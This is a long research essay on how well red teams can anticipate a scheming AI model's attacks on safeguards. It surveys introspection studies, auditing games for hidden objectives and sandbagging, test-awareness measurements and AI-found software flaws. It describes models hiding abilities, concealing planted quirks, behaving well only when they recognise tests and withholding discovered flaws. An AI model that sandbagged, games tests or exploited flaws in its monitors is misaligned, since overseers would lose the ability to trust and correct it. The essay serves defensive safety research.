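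The human expert needed much less practice, and after studying game records understood the attack well enough to beat Leela Zero too. A general-purpose model that understands why an attack works might adapt in the same way, though these experiments do not test this. If so, the low win rates of a program trained on one opponent may understate what such a model could do.

Mathematics is closer to what a model with few attempts would face, because there is no opponent to practise against and Astra solved some problems in a single run. But a model working in Lean can check its proof before submitting it, whereas a scheming model usually could not check in advance whether a plan would get past safeguards it had never seen.

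OpenAI's release shows that a capable model can be wrong about its own ideas. Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors. That is a small number, but mathematicians had barely begun to read the papers. A scheming model may not be able to recover from an error the way a mathematician can correct or withdraw a faulty proof, because a failed attack may already have exposed it.

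The red team does have practice and feedback, and it can use AI search to look for strategies that people would not think of. The Go results support this approach, because the trained attackers found weaknesses that years of ordinary use had not revealed. But those attackers practised in exactly the game they would later play. A copy of a company's computer systems is never that complete, so practising on it cannot reveal a strategy that depends on something the copy leaves out.

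## Experiments on what models know about themselves and about being tested

A red team that practises in a perfect copy of a company's systems may still not know everything the model knows. Researchers have studied two abilities that might give a scheming model this advantage: predicting its own behaviour better than outsiders can, and recognising whether its current task is a test.

### When a quirk matters

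Large models have many quirks, or regular oddities of behaviour, and most are harmless. A quirk makes a red-team estimate less reliable only if it meets three conditions:

1. The model knows about the quirk, at least well enough to plan around it.
2. The red team does not know about it.
3. The quirk bears on the safeguards.

For example, developers may have one copy of a model review the work of another. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the copy being reviewed may know that its reviewer shares this weakness. A red team that also knows about the weakness can include it in its tests. A fondness for owls, as in the subliminal learning experiments, would probably not meet the third condition.

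Even if each condition rules out most quirks, one quirk may still meet all three. Suppose a model has 200 quirks and is aware of 10% of them, the red team misses half of those, and 2% of the ones it misses are relevant to the safeguards. Each quirk then has a one in 1,000 chance of meeting all three conditions, and the chance that at least one of the 200 does is about 18%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the quirks as independent. A real red team would probably look hardest at behaviour relevant to the safeguards, which would lower that chance.

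### Predicting one's own behaviour

Evidence on the first condition comes mainly from experiments that compare a model with a well-informed outsider. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, set up the comparison as follows:

1. They recorded one model's answers to many short prompts, such as a request to name the next animal in a list.
2. They trained that model on hypothetical questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its answer would be. It had to reply without reasoning in writing first.
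3. They trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples, all about the first model's behaviour.
4. They asked both models to predict the first model's behaviour on sets of prompts that they had held back from training.

Both models learned from the same record, so a consistent advantage for the model predicting itself suggests that it draws on something the record does not contain. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%), so a difference in general ability does not explain the results. A shortage of training data does not explain them either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

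Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A red team relying on records from before such an update might have outdated information, while the model's knowledge of itself had at least partly updated.

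The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. The models did no better than guessing the most common outcome when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then extracting the property it was asked about. That might work for a one-word answer but not for a long one. GPT-4o was also slightly more accurate than Llama itself, at 76.5% against 74.5%, in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answers.

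Training models to predict their own behavior also did not clearly improve their ability to coordinate with copies of themselves, deliberately underperform or use steganography. These failures are more relevant to scheming than the successes, because an attack on a company's safeguards would usually take many steps. However, the models are from 2024, and newer ones may be able to predict longer sequences of their own actions.

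Models can sometimes describe habits that they have acquired in training. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, cite an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models could then state that their code was insecure. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 different habits in models for *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models for testing methods of finding hidden behaviour. The models often admitted to their habits when someone asked directly, which suggests that they knew about them. (Some had trained on documents describing the habit, so their admissions are less surprising.)

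Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess. The models admitted to their quirks much less often but still had them. A red team could learn something useful by asking a model about its quirks, but it could not treat a denial as evidence that the model had none.

### Whether outsiders can know as much

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can learn that fact more reliably than an outsider could. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add that the outsider should use no more computation than the model does. This condition suits red-teaming, because a red team with unlimited time and computing power could discover almost any quirk. Song and colleagues asked four models whether their temperature setting was high or low. The models did no better than chance, and no better than other models guessing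 from the same text. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always said the temperature was high, whatever it really was.

Song, Mahowald and Hu doubt that Binder and colleagues' result shows privileged access, since two models may predict each other badly simply because they are different. They therefore tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. They compared each model's answers to questions about grammar with the probabilities it gave to the sentences themselves. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

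This is a good objection to the claim that models introspect, but it is less reassuring for a red team, because people are much less like the model than its twin is. The model could have an advantage over the red team even without special access to its own workings. The red team can narrow the gap by experimenting with copies of the model, as long as those copies behave naturally.

Later studies disagree about privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict their own and each other's responses to altered prompts. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports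 privileged access in frontier models, although success on one task did not readily carry over to another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the results as mixed.

A red team would gain most from the comparison in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) between models' predictions of their own behaviour and an outside analyst's. The models and the analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, read the same record of the models' past behaviour and predicted how the models would behave on new tests. The analyst's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the models' real behaviour, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions. Showing the models the exact test questions raised their correlation only to 0.24, less than a third of the highest value possible given the noise in the data.

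In this experiment, then, a good record of a model's behaviour was more useful for predicting that behaviour than being the model. A red team can compile such a record and ask a different model to analyse it, which also avoids relying on a possible schemer's account of itself. But the record will be little help with situations that nobody thought to try, and even the analysing model's predictions were poor.

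### Noticing changes inside the model

A model might also know something about its internal state that never shows in its behaviour. Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He found the pattern of internal activity that a model produces for a word such as "dust", added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

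At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Most other Claude models did worse. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never reported an injected thought. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". When Lindsey simply asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injected concept.

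In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. They attribute the ability largely to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

A simpler explanation for these results is that the models notice something is odd without knowing what. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its internal activity alone. Two open models that had done well on the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too, and could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart even when they had a separate answer for each. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models could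 detect an injection but not identify the concept, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Neither result rules out a finer ability in Claude, which outside researchers cannot test in the same way.

A vague sense that something is wrong might be enough for a scheming model to behave well until the feeling passed, even if it did not know what its developers were doing. This would help the model only when developers alter its internal activity, because it would have nothing to notice if they merely read it. Lindsey describes the connection with scheming as speculative, and a model that misses four injections in five could not rely on this ability. He found that the two most capable models in his tests did best overall, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones.

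### How much a red team can find out

The second condition depends on how well people can investigate a model they can run as often as they like. Binder and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to know how a model would behave in a situation can put it in that situation. This is more reliable than a prediction unless the model behaves differently because it recognises the test, but the red team has to think of each quirk before it can check for it, and that is difficult.

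Auditing games measure how well investigators can find a hidden behaviour that another group has planted in a model, without knowing in advance what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams succeeded in an earlier game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Those three teams discovered that the model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. Four teams are too few to give a useful estimate of the success rate. If each team had the same chance of finding the objective, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 19% to 99%.

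A later game went worse for the investigators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, gave auditors five models, two of which hid some of their abilities on certain tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

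Taylor and colleagues gave the honest models harmless quirks to mislead the auditors. A red team may face the same problem even when nobody has planted the quirks, because a model with many of them gives investigators many false leads. More encouragingly, training an underperforming model in the game on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement was not a reliable sign that a model had been underperforming. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model which underperforms for its own reasons might resist such training more than theirs did.

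Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator so that they could repeat the search many times. The agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to conceal it. For the hardest group of models, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points.

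The agent sometimes failed even when it had the evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and summaries of its conversations described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Other tools made results worse by suggesting false leads. The agent did worse overall when it could read summaries from an automated search for bad behaviour, partly because it followed up the search's suggestions instead of exploring. A red team that relies heavily on one AI tool could narrow its search in the same way.

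A behaviour that appeared in only one context was especially easy to miss. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

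These experiments may make the task look easier than it is in practice. The investigators knew there was something to find, and because people had invented the behaviours, other people could imagine them. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that their method of planting behaviours may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. On the other hand, a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably have found more. A red team also has less to explain than an auditor, because it can ignore any quirk that would not improve on its best attack.

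Many of the planted behaviours would probably be useless in an attack. A model's concern for the dignity of inanimate objects, for example, is unlikely to help it get past any safeguards. But one of the 14 behaviours was presenting code that only passes the tests as a complete solution, and another was writing flawed rules for rewarding other models. Either could matter where those tests or rewards are part of the safeguards. The researchers chose the list, so it cannot show how common such habits are in models without planted behaviours.

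### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness concerns a model's situation rather than its habits. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Joe Needham and colleagues with the first systematic measurement of it, in 2025. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models which came from tests and which from real use.

The results use a score called AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The best score in the 2025 study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks with tools. The agent score is more worrying because scheming research is mostly about agents.

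Li and colleagues updated the measurement with 746 transcripts and 12 models. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the interaction seemed to serve a real need, and averaged its answers. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's). Stronger models have come out since, and they may well score higher.

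The scores also depend on how they were measured. Questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. Every model was more likely to judge a real conversation as real if a Claude model had taken part in it. Li and colleagues took their real conversations from public collections, which may differ from the traffic that any one company's models receive. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. A scheming model would have a reason to pretend that it could not recognise tests, which would make its score too low.

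A model can score highly and still be unsure when nobody is testing it. In one comparison, six models labelled real coding conversations as tests about half the time, perhaps partly because the questions had suggested the idea of testing. A scheming model that made this mistake would pass up many opportunities, which would make it less dangerous in the short run, but a patient model could wait for a situation that looked unmistakably real.

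Asking a model whether something is a test shows whether it can recognise one, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted. Some models do consider it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in an experiment on scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training. These figures cover only what a model writes down, so they may miss cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it.

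There is also evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues describe several experiments in which strengthening or removing a model's internal signs of test awareness changed its behaviour on safety tests. A model may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

### What recognition does to a clean record

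Good behaviour in a test is evidence that a model is harmless only if a scheming model would have behaved differently. Suppose a scheming model misbehaves in half of the tests it mistakes for real situations, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions when it detected an emissions test. The table shows the probability that this model passes all 20 tests, and the probability that a model that has passed them all is scheming, if scheming and harmless were equally likely at the start. It assumes that the tests are independent and that a harmless model always passes.

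| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that it passes all 20 | Probability of scheming after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |
| 80% | 12% | 11% |
| 99% | 90% | 47% |

At 99% recognition, the developers have learned almost nothing from the 20 tests. Assuming the tests are independent also overstates how informative they are, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others of the same design.

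Whether a model recognises a test matters less in control evaluations, since the red team supplies the attack, but it can still affect the result if AI models are part of the safeguards. A copy of the model that reviews other copies' work might be strict when it recognises a test and lenient in real use. The red team would then overestimate how well the safeguard protects the company.

A model that can recognise tests can wait to attack until nobody is testing it, which, as the earlier arithmetic showed, can raise its success rate far above the average. A red team can allow for this by planning its attacks as if the model always knows when it is being tested. The team still has to work out how real use differs from the test in ways that would help an attacker, such as busier reviewers or a connection that the test environment lacks.

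## Software flaws that AI found after years of human search

Software security provides the best record of what skilled people fail to find. For decades, companies and intelligence services have paid experts to look for flaws, and automated tools have searched too. When somebody finds an old flaw, the history of the code usually shows how long it had been there. This record is directly relevant to control evaluations because most safeguards are software. A model that knows a zero-day in one of them may have a strategy that the red team never tested.

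People missed these flaws, but almost all of them are of known kinds. Every competent red team expects software to contain flaws that the team hasn't found. The team doesn't know how many are left, or whether the model can find ones that the team and its tools cannot.

### How long flaws stayed hidden before AI

The historical baseline comes from RAND, an American research organisation. It obtained data on more than 200 zero-days from a group that finds them and keeps them private. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) asked how long such flaws stay unknown to the public and what percentage of them other people independently discover and disclose in a given period.

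On average, the flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after their first private discovery. According to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017), a quarter stayed hidden for less than 1.51 years and a quarter for more than 9.5. Severe flaws did not become public any faster than minor ones, as The Intercept (2017) reported, and neither did flaws in widely available programs.

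These figures are close to what we would see if every flaw had the same chance of coming to light each year. With an average of 6.9 years, a constant chance would put the quartiles at about 2.0 and 9.6 years. If that is roughly right, a flaw that had stayed secret for five years was about as likely to stay secret for another year as one just found. In that case, years of scrutiny were poor evidence that people were getting close to finding the remaining flaws.

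People also seldom found the same flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the chance that a flaw became public within the first ninety days at less than 1%. At that rate, a human red team with three months would be unlikely to find a particular flaw that a model knew about. However, the figure describes people searching software in general, and a team that concentrates on one company's safeguards should do better. The dataset is also small and may be unrepresentative. It leaves out anyone who rediscovered a flaw and kept quiet, so the true overlap was probably higher.

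### What Claude Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it released only to selected companies and software maintainers because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the model on zero-days because it could not have learned about them from its training data. They gave many copies of the model a program, its source code and a short request to find a security flaw. Each copy focused on a different file and could run the program to check its ideas, and a final copy screened the reports.

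The oldest flaw they describe had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. OpenBSD is known for being unusually secure, as Anthropic noted when it announced the model. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer who added the code in November 1998 confirmed that it contained the flaw from the start.

The search of OpenBSD that found the 27-year-old flaw took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. If one run in 1,000 finds a flaw like this, a red team that makes 100 runs with the same model has about a 10% chance of finding it, and needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. A red team that stops early can therefore miss a flaw that its model is able to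 find.

Another flaw, a memory error in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, and researchers have written whole papers on how to fuzz software of its type, but according to Carlini and colleagues every fuzzer and every human reviewer had missed this flaw. They don't consider it critical, and think it would be hard to use in an attack. (The programming mistake behind it dates from 2003, but it became a security problem only when somebody reorganised the code in 2010.)

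Anthropic also hired security professionals to check the model's reports by hand. Across 198 reports, the reviewers' severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. These figures measure agreement on severity and don't show how many of the model's unreviewed reports were false alarms.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* later reported a larger count. By 22 May, the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. At that rate, about 20,900 of all the candidates would be real, but the reviewed ones were probably not a random sample. Even if none of the others were real, people had still missed 1,726 flaws.

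The model was less accurate at rating severity. Of 27 findings listed in the public catalogue of flaws, it overstated the severity of 13 and understated one. Independent scoring and the maintainers confirmed only one of its eight "critical" ratings. A flaw's severity depends on how people set up and use the software, which is hard to tell from source code. A scheming model might similarly overrate a flaw in its safeguards and expose itself by trying to exploit it. But a model that works inside a company may learn a good deal about how that company has set up its systems.

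### How much of this was new

Critics have questioned how large the advance was and who deserves credit for it. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the published cases a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model had wrongly flagged sound code. The later count is only a partial answer, because it covers only the reports Anthropic chose to send out. Schneier and Lie also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, public models.

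There is a dispute over which AI model first found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Anthropic's launch post in April credited Mythos Preview with finding it unaided. The security blog flyingpenguin points out that FreeBSD had already fixed the flaw on 26 March, and that its notice credited an Anthropic researcher "using Claude" without naming a model. The blog concludes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, probably found the flaw first. That is possible, but Carlini and colleagues had been testing Mythos Preview for about a month before the launch, so they may have used it to find the flaw before FreeBSD published its notice.

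According to flyingpenguin, Aisle later tried eight open models on the same flaw, and all eight detected it. Tests like this are easier than searching an operating system for unknown flaws, because somebody has already located the flaw.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the most careful independent review, found a clear advance in exploiting known flaws but could not determine whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at discovering new ones. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than in their 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

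Epoch AI also discusses curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the model was as capable as elite human researchers but had found no entirely new classes of flaw.

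Red teams would benefit if the sceptics were right that cheap, public models can find what people missed, because red teams could use those models too. The curl case suggests that a thorough search with earlier AI tools may leave a newer model little to find, at least in a small, well-maintained program. People had still overlooked the OpenBSD flaw for 27 years, whichever model deserves credit for finding it.

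### One flaw, found twice

Models from Google and Anthropic have also separately found the same 18-year-old flaw. It was a memory error in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts. The EDK II project published a notice about it on 22 October 2026, and the companies described their discoveries in late November. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's firmware team found the flaw in May with a system built on its Gemini models. An unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September, working only from the code.

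In January 2024, researchers disclosed nine other flaws in the same package, which gave people good reason to look for more, and several groups then started fuzzing it. TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* remarks that those projects evidently missed this flaw. However, the package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, so it was not carefully searched throughout its 18 years of existence.

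The two discoveries were roughly four months apart. That gap is much shorter than we would expect from RAND's figures, which suggests that strong models tend to find the same flaws. When Cloudflare, an internet company, tested Mythos Preview on its own code, other leading models in the same set-up also found "a fair number" of the same bugs. But neither case gives a usable rate of overlap, and a double discovery is more likely to be reported than two searches that found different things.

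The firmware case is also less reassuring when considered from the summer of 2026. From May until September, Google's team knew about a serious flaw that, as far as the public accounts show, Anthropic's models had not found. A red team relying on those models in June could easily have missed it.

Attackers may be able to use a flaw long after someone finds it. According to TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable*, the two finders of one flaw had planned to keep it private until January 2027, but a manufacturer published the fix early. Each hardware maker then had to adapt the fix and send it to its customers, which could take months.

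### Knowing what to look for

Some flaws are hard to find because nothing visibly goes wrong. For example, an online shop's software might let a customer claim the same refund twice. The program does not crash, but it breaks a rule that its programmers had in mind and may never have written down. Programmers call this a logic bug. Most automated tools look for crashes, so they seldom detect logic bugs.

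In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* gives the design:

1. The researchers chose 21 known logic bugs, disclosed between 2016 and 2026, from four programs: SQLite (nine), image-png (eight), zstd (three) and Brotli (one).
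2. They gave a model the source code from before the fix, and did not show it the fix.
3. In "blind" trials the model had only the code and had to work out which rule it broke. In "informed" trials the researchers told it the rule.
4. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. A bug counted as found if an input made the old and the fixed versions of the program behave differently.
5. The researchers made three runs per bug with each method, and one success was enough.

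The methods differ in how much they rely on reading the code. In agentic code review, the model reads the program, suggests what might be wrong and tests each idea. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue that the code always obeys a rule and looks for the point where the argument fails. The model can also help a fuzzer generate inputs, or direct a symbolic execution engine, which treats inputs as unknowns and analyzes many of them at once. The table shows how many of the 21 bugs Claude Mythos 5 found with each method.

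| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

In agentic code review, the model missed at least nine bugs when it had only the code, but could demonstrate them when it knew the rule. The difficulty with these bugs was knowing what to look for. Anthropic's researchers reached the same view, and described forming the hypothesis from the code alone as a continuing challenge.

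The gap has two possible explanations, and the benchmark cannot separate them. The model may have been unable to come up with the rule, or it may have been able to but spent its effort on the program's many other unwritten rules. If its effort went elsewhere, a red team can run it more times. More runs will help much less if the model could not come up with the rule, and the team will then need people or other models that come up with different rules.

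A red team will get far more from its AI tools if it can tell them which property a safeguard must have than if it asks them to find any flaw. A scheming model may have a similar advantage if it learns from its daily work which rule a company's software is likely to break.

The same runs also found 316 other bugs in those old versions of the four programs, so a search can evidently miss its target bug and still find many others. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of the 316, and Anthropic was reporting the remaining 127. A language model checked the bugs, so a few may not be real.

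Newer models did much better in the blind trials of agentic code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of this improvement may come from memory. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed after that. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Memory cannot easily explain that improvement, though the numbers are small.

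In a separate search for new logic bugs in current software, the researchers found more than 100 in the part of Linux that checks whether certain programs are safe to run. They also found several dozen in the compiler for Rust, a programming language that people choose for its safety checks. Both check other programs for mistakes. The safeguards around an AI model do a similar job, and there is no reason to think they contain fewer bugs.

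### Estimating what both searches missed

Researchers can estimate how many flaws two searches both missed by comparing the results. In November 2026, the security company Forescout published figures that allow such an estimate. Its researchers built a system around Claude models and used it to search ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over networks. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* reports that they confirmed 99 flaws and compared them with a list of 82 known ones. Thirty-three flaws were in both sets, so 66 of the 99 were new.

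1. The system found 33 of the 82 known flaws, or about 40%.
2. Suppose it also found about 40% of the flaws that nobody knew about. Then its 99 confirmed flaws are about 40% of the total.
3. The total is therefore about 82 × 99 / 33 = 246.
4. The two searches together found 82 + 66 = 148 flaws, which leaves about 98 that neither found.

Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes this figure uncertain. The usual formula for such estimates gives a 95% range of about 190 to 290 for the total, so the number that both missed could be from about 45 to 145.

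The formula's main assumption is that a flaw that is easy for one search to find is no easier than average for the other. Suppose there are 100 easy flaws and 400 hard ones, and each of two searches finds 60% of the easy flaws and 5% of the hard ones. Each search finds 80 flaws, and about 37 are found by both. The formula estimates a total of 80 × 80 / 37, or about 173, when there are really 500. Both searches found mostly easy flaws, so they overlapped a great deal, which made it look as if few flaws were left.

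Forescout's two searches probably had this problem. The researchers based the AI system's 32 scanning rules on records of earlier investigations, so the system looked for the kinds of mistakes that people had already found. It did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic, and worse on flaws of logic or design. Shared methods like these push the estimate below the true total. Like the Good–Turing estimate, it also leaves out flaws that neither search could have found.

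The formula also assumes that both searches covered the same software. People had studied seven of the ten stacks before, and it is unclear from Help Net Security's account whether the 82 known flaws include any from the other three. If they don't, the system's findings in those three stacks should not count. If 30 of the 99 came from there, for example, the estimate for the seven stacks would be 82 × 69 / 33, or about 171, of which both searches missed about 53. This error pushes the estimate up, so 98 could be too high or too low. In both calculations, though, dozens of flaws remain that neither search found.

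Forescout's earlier human search, *Project Memoria*, lasted 18 months and found 97 flaws in 14 stacks. Researchers spent about nine months of that time analysing code by hand. The AI system and the people who checked its results took about 90 hours, not counting the work of building the system. Forescout had already seen an AI tool find a flaw in code that its own researchers had analysed by hand, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reported in April.

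But the AI system also missed 49 of the 82 known flaws, or 60%. A red team that replaced its experts with this system would have missed those flaws, while a team without the system would have missed the 66 new ones. Forescout's head of research, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours*, said AI had greatly shortened the work of expert researchers but had not removed the need for them.

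### Red teams with AI tools

These results are a good reason for red teams to use the strongest models they can get. The tools cost little compared with expert time, and they find flaws that people have missed for decades. Models from different companies also seem to find the same flaws more often than different people do. A team can combine several models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system that runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models and helped researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows, four of them critical. If a model under test is likely to find a particular flaw, a team with several comparable models and many runs has a fair chance of finding it first.

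The team doesn't have to find every flaw to get the estimate right. Suppose the safeguards contain three equally useful flaws that the model knows about, and the team has a 40% chance of finding each, roughly the share of known flaws that Forescout's system found. The team then has about a 78% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to show how well such an attack works. But developers will normally fix whatever the team finds and rely on the repaired safeguards. Those are free of all three flaws only if the team found every one, and the chance of that is about 6%. A partial search is therefore much better at showing that safeguards are weak than at showing that repaired ones are strong.

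AI tools help a red team less when the model being tested is stronger than the tools. Opus 4.5 can have found at most five of the 15 logic bugs that Mythos 5.2 found, so a red team using the older model would have missed at least ten. Two models released only months apart differed even more in their ability to exploit flaws. In Anthropic's test on known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice, while Mythos Preview did so in 181 of 250 trials. Help Net Security notes that the test left out some of the browser's defences and that nobody has independently repeated it. Even so, a red team that knows about a flaw could wrongly conclude that it is harmless because the team's own tools failed to exploit it.

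Stronger models can also combine flaws. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could join several minor bugs into one serious attack, while other models would identify an interesting bug and then stop. A hundred minor flaws can be combined into 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so a red team that knew every individual flaw could still miss many possible attacks.

A red team can match the attacker's capability by using the tested model itself as its tool, but only if the model tries its best. In the search that uncovered the OpenBSD flaw, nearly every run could have missed it without seeming odd, so a model that found such a flaw and hid it would be hard to tell from one that was unlucky. Developers could check the model's effort on known bugs, but recent models remember many of those, so a scheming model could do well on the bugs it recognised and withhold any new ones.

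Models may also share blind spots. Schneier and Lie expect language models to do worst on software unlike their training data, such as industrial control systems, and a company's in-house safeguards may also be unlike that data. Several tools with the same blind spot that all find nothing may therefore give little more reassurance than one. If the tested model shares the blind spot, it cannot use the flaws the tools miss either. That protection may not last, because the model could learn how the safeguards work while doing its job, or a later version could lack the blind spot.

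A red team can partly address this problem without finding a real flaw. It can assume that one component of the safeguards has a flaw that lets the model past it, then test whether the other components still prevent harm. Ten components require ten such tests, plus 45 more if the team also assumes that any two could fail together. That many tests is manageable, and they cover flaws that no person or model has found yet, provided that the team's list of components is complete.

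## Cases where testers overlooked a whole kind of attack

Almost all of the software flaws that AI models have found are of kinds that security experts already knew. In some rarer, well-documented cases, skilled testers missed a whole kind of attack, or knew about one and still relied on tests that could not reveal it. None of these cases involves a model that researchers have shown to be scheming, but they show which assumptions failed and how people eventually noticed.

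### An attack that the designers kept secret

In 1977 the United States adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher IBM developed to protect commercial data such as messages from cash machines. The government published the whole algorithm, so anyone could try to break it. But IBM did not explain some of its design choices, and many people suspected it was hiding a deliberate weakness.

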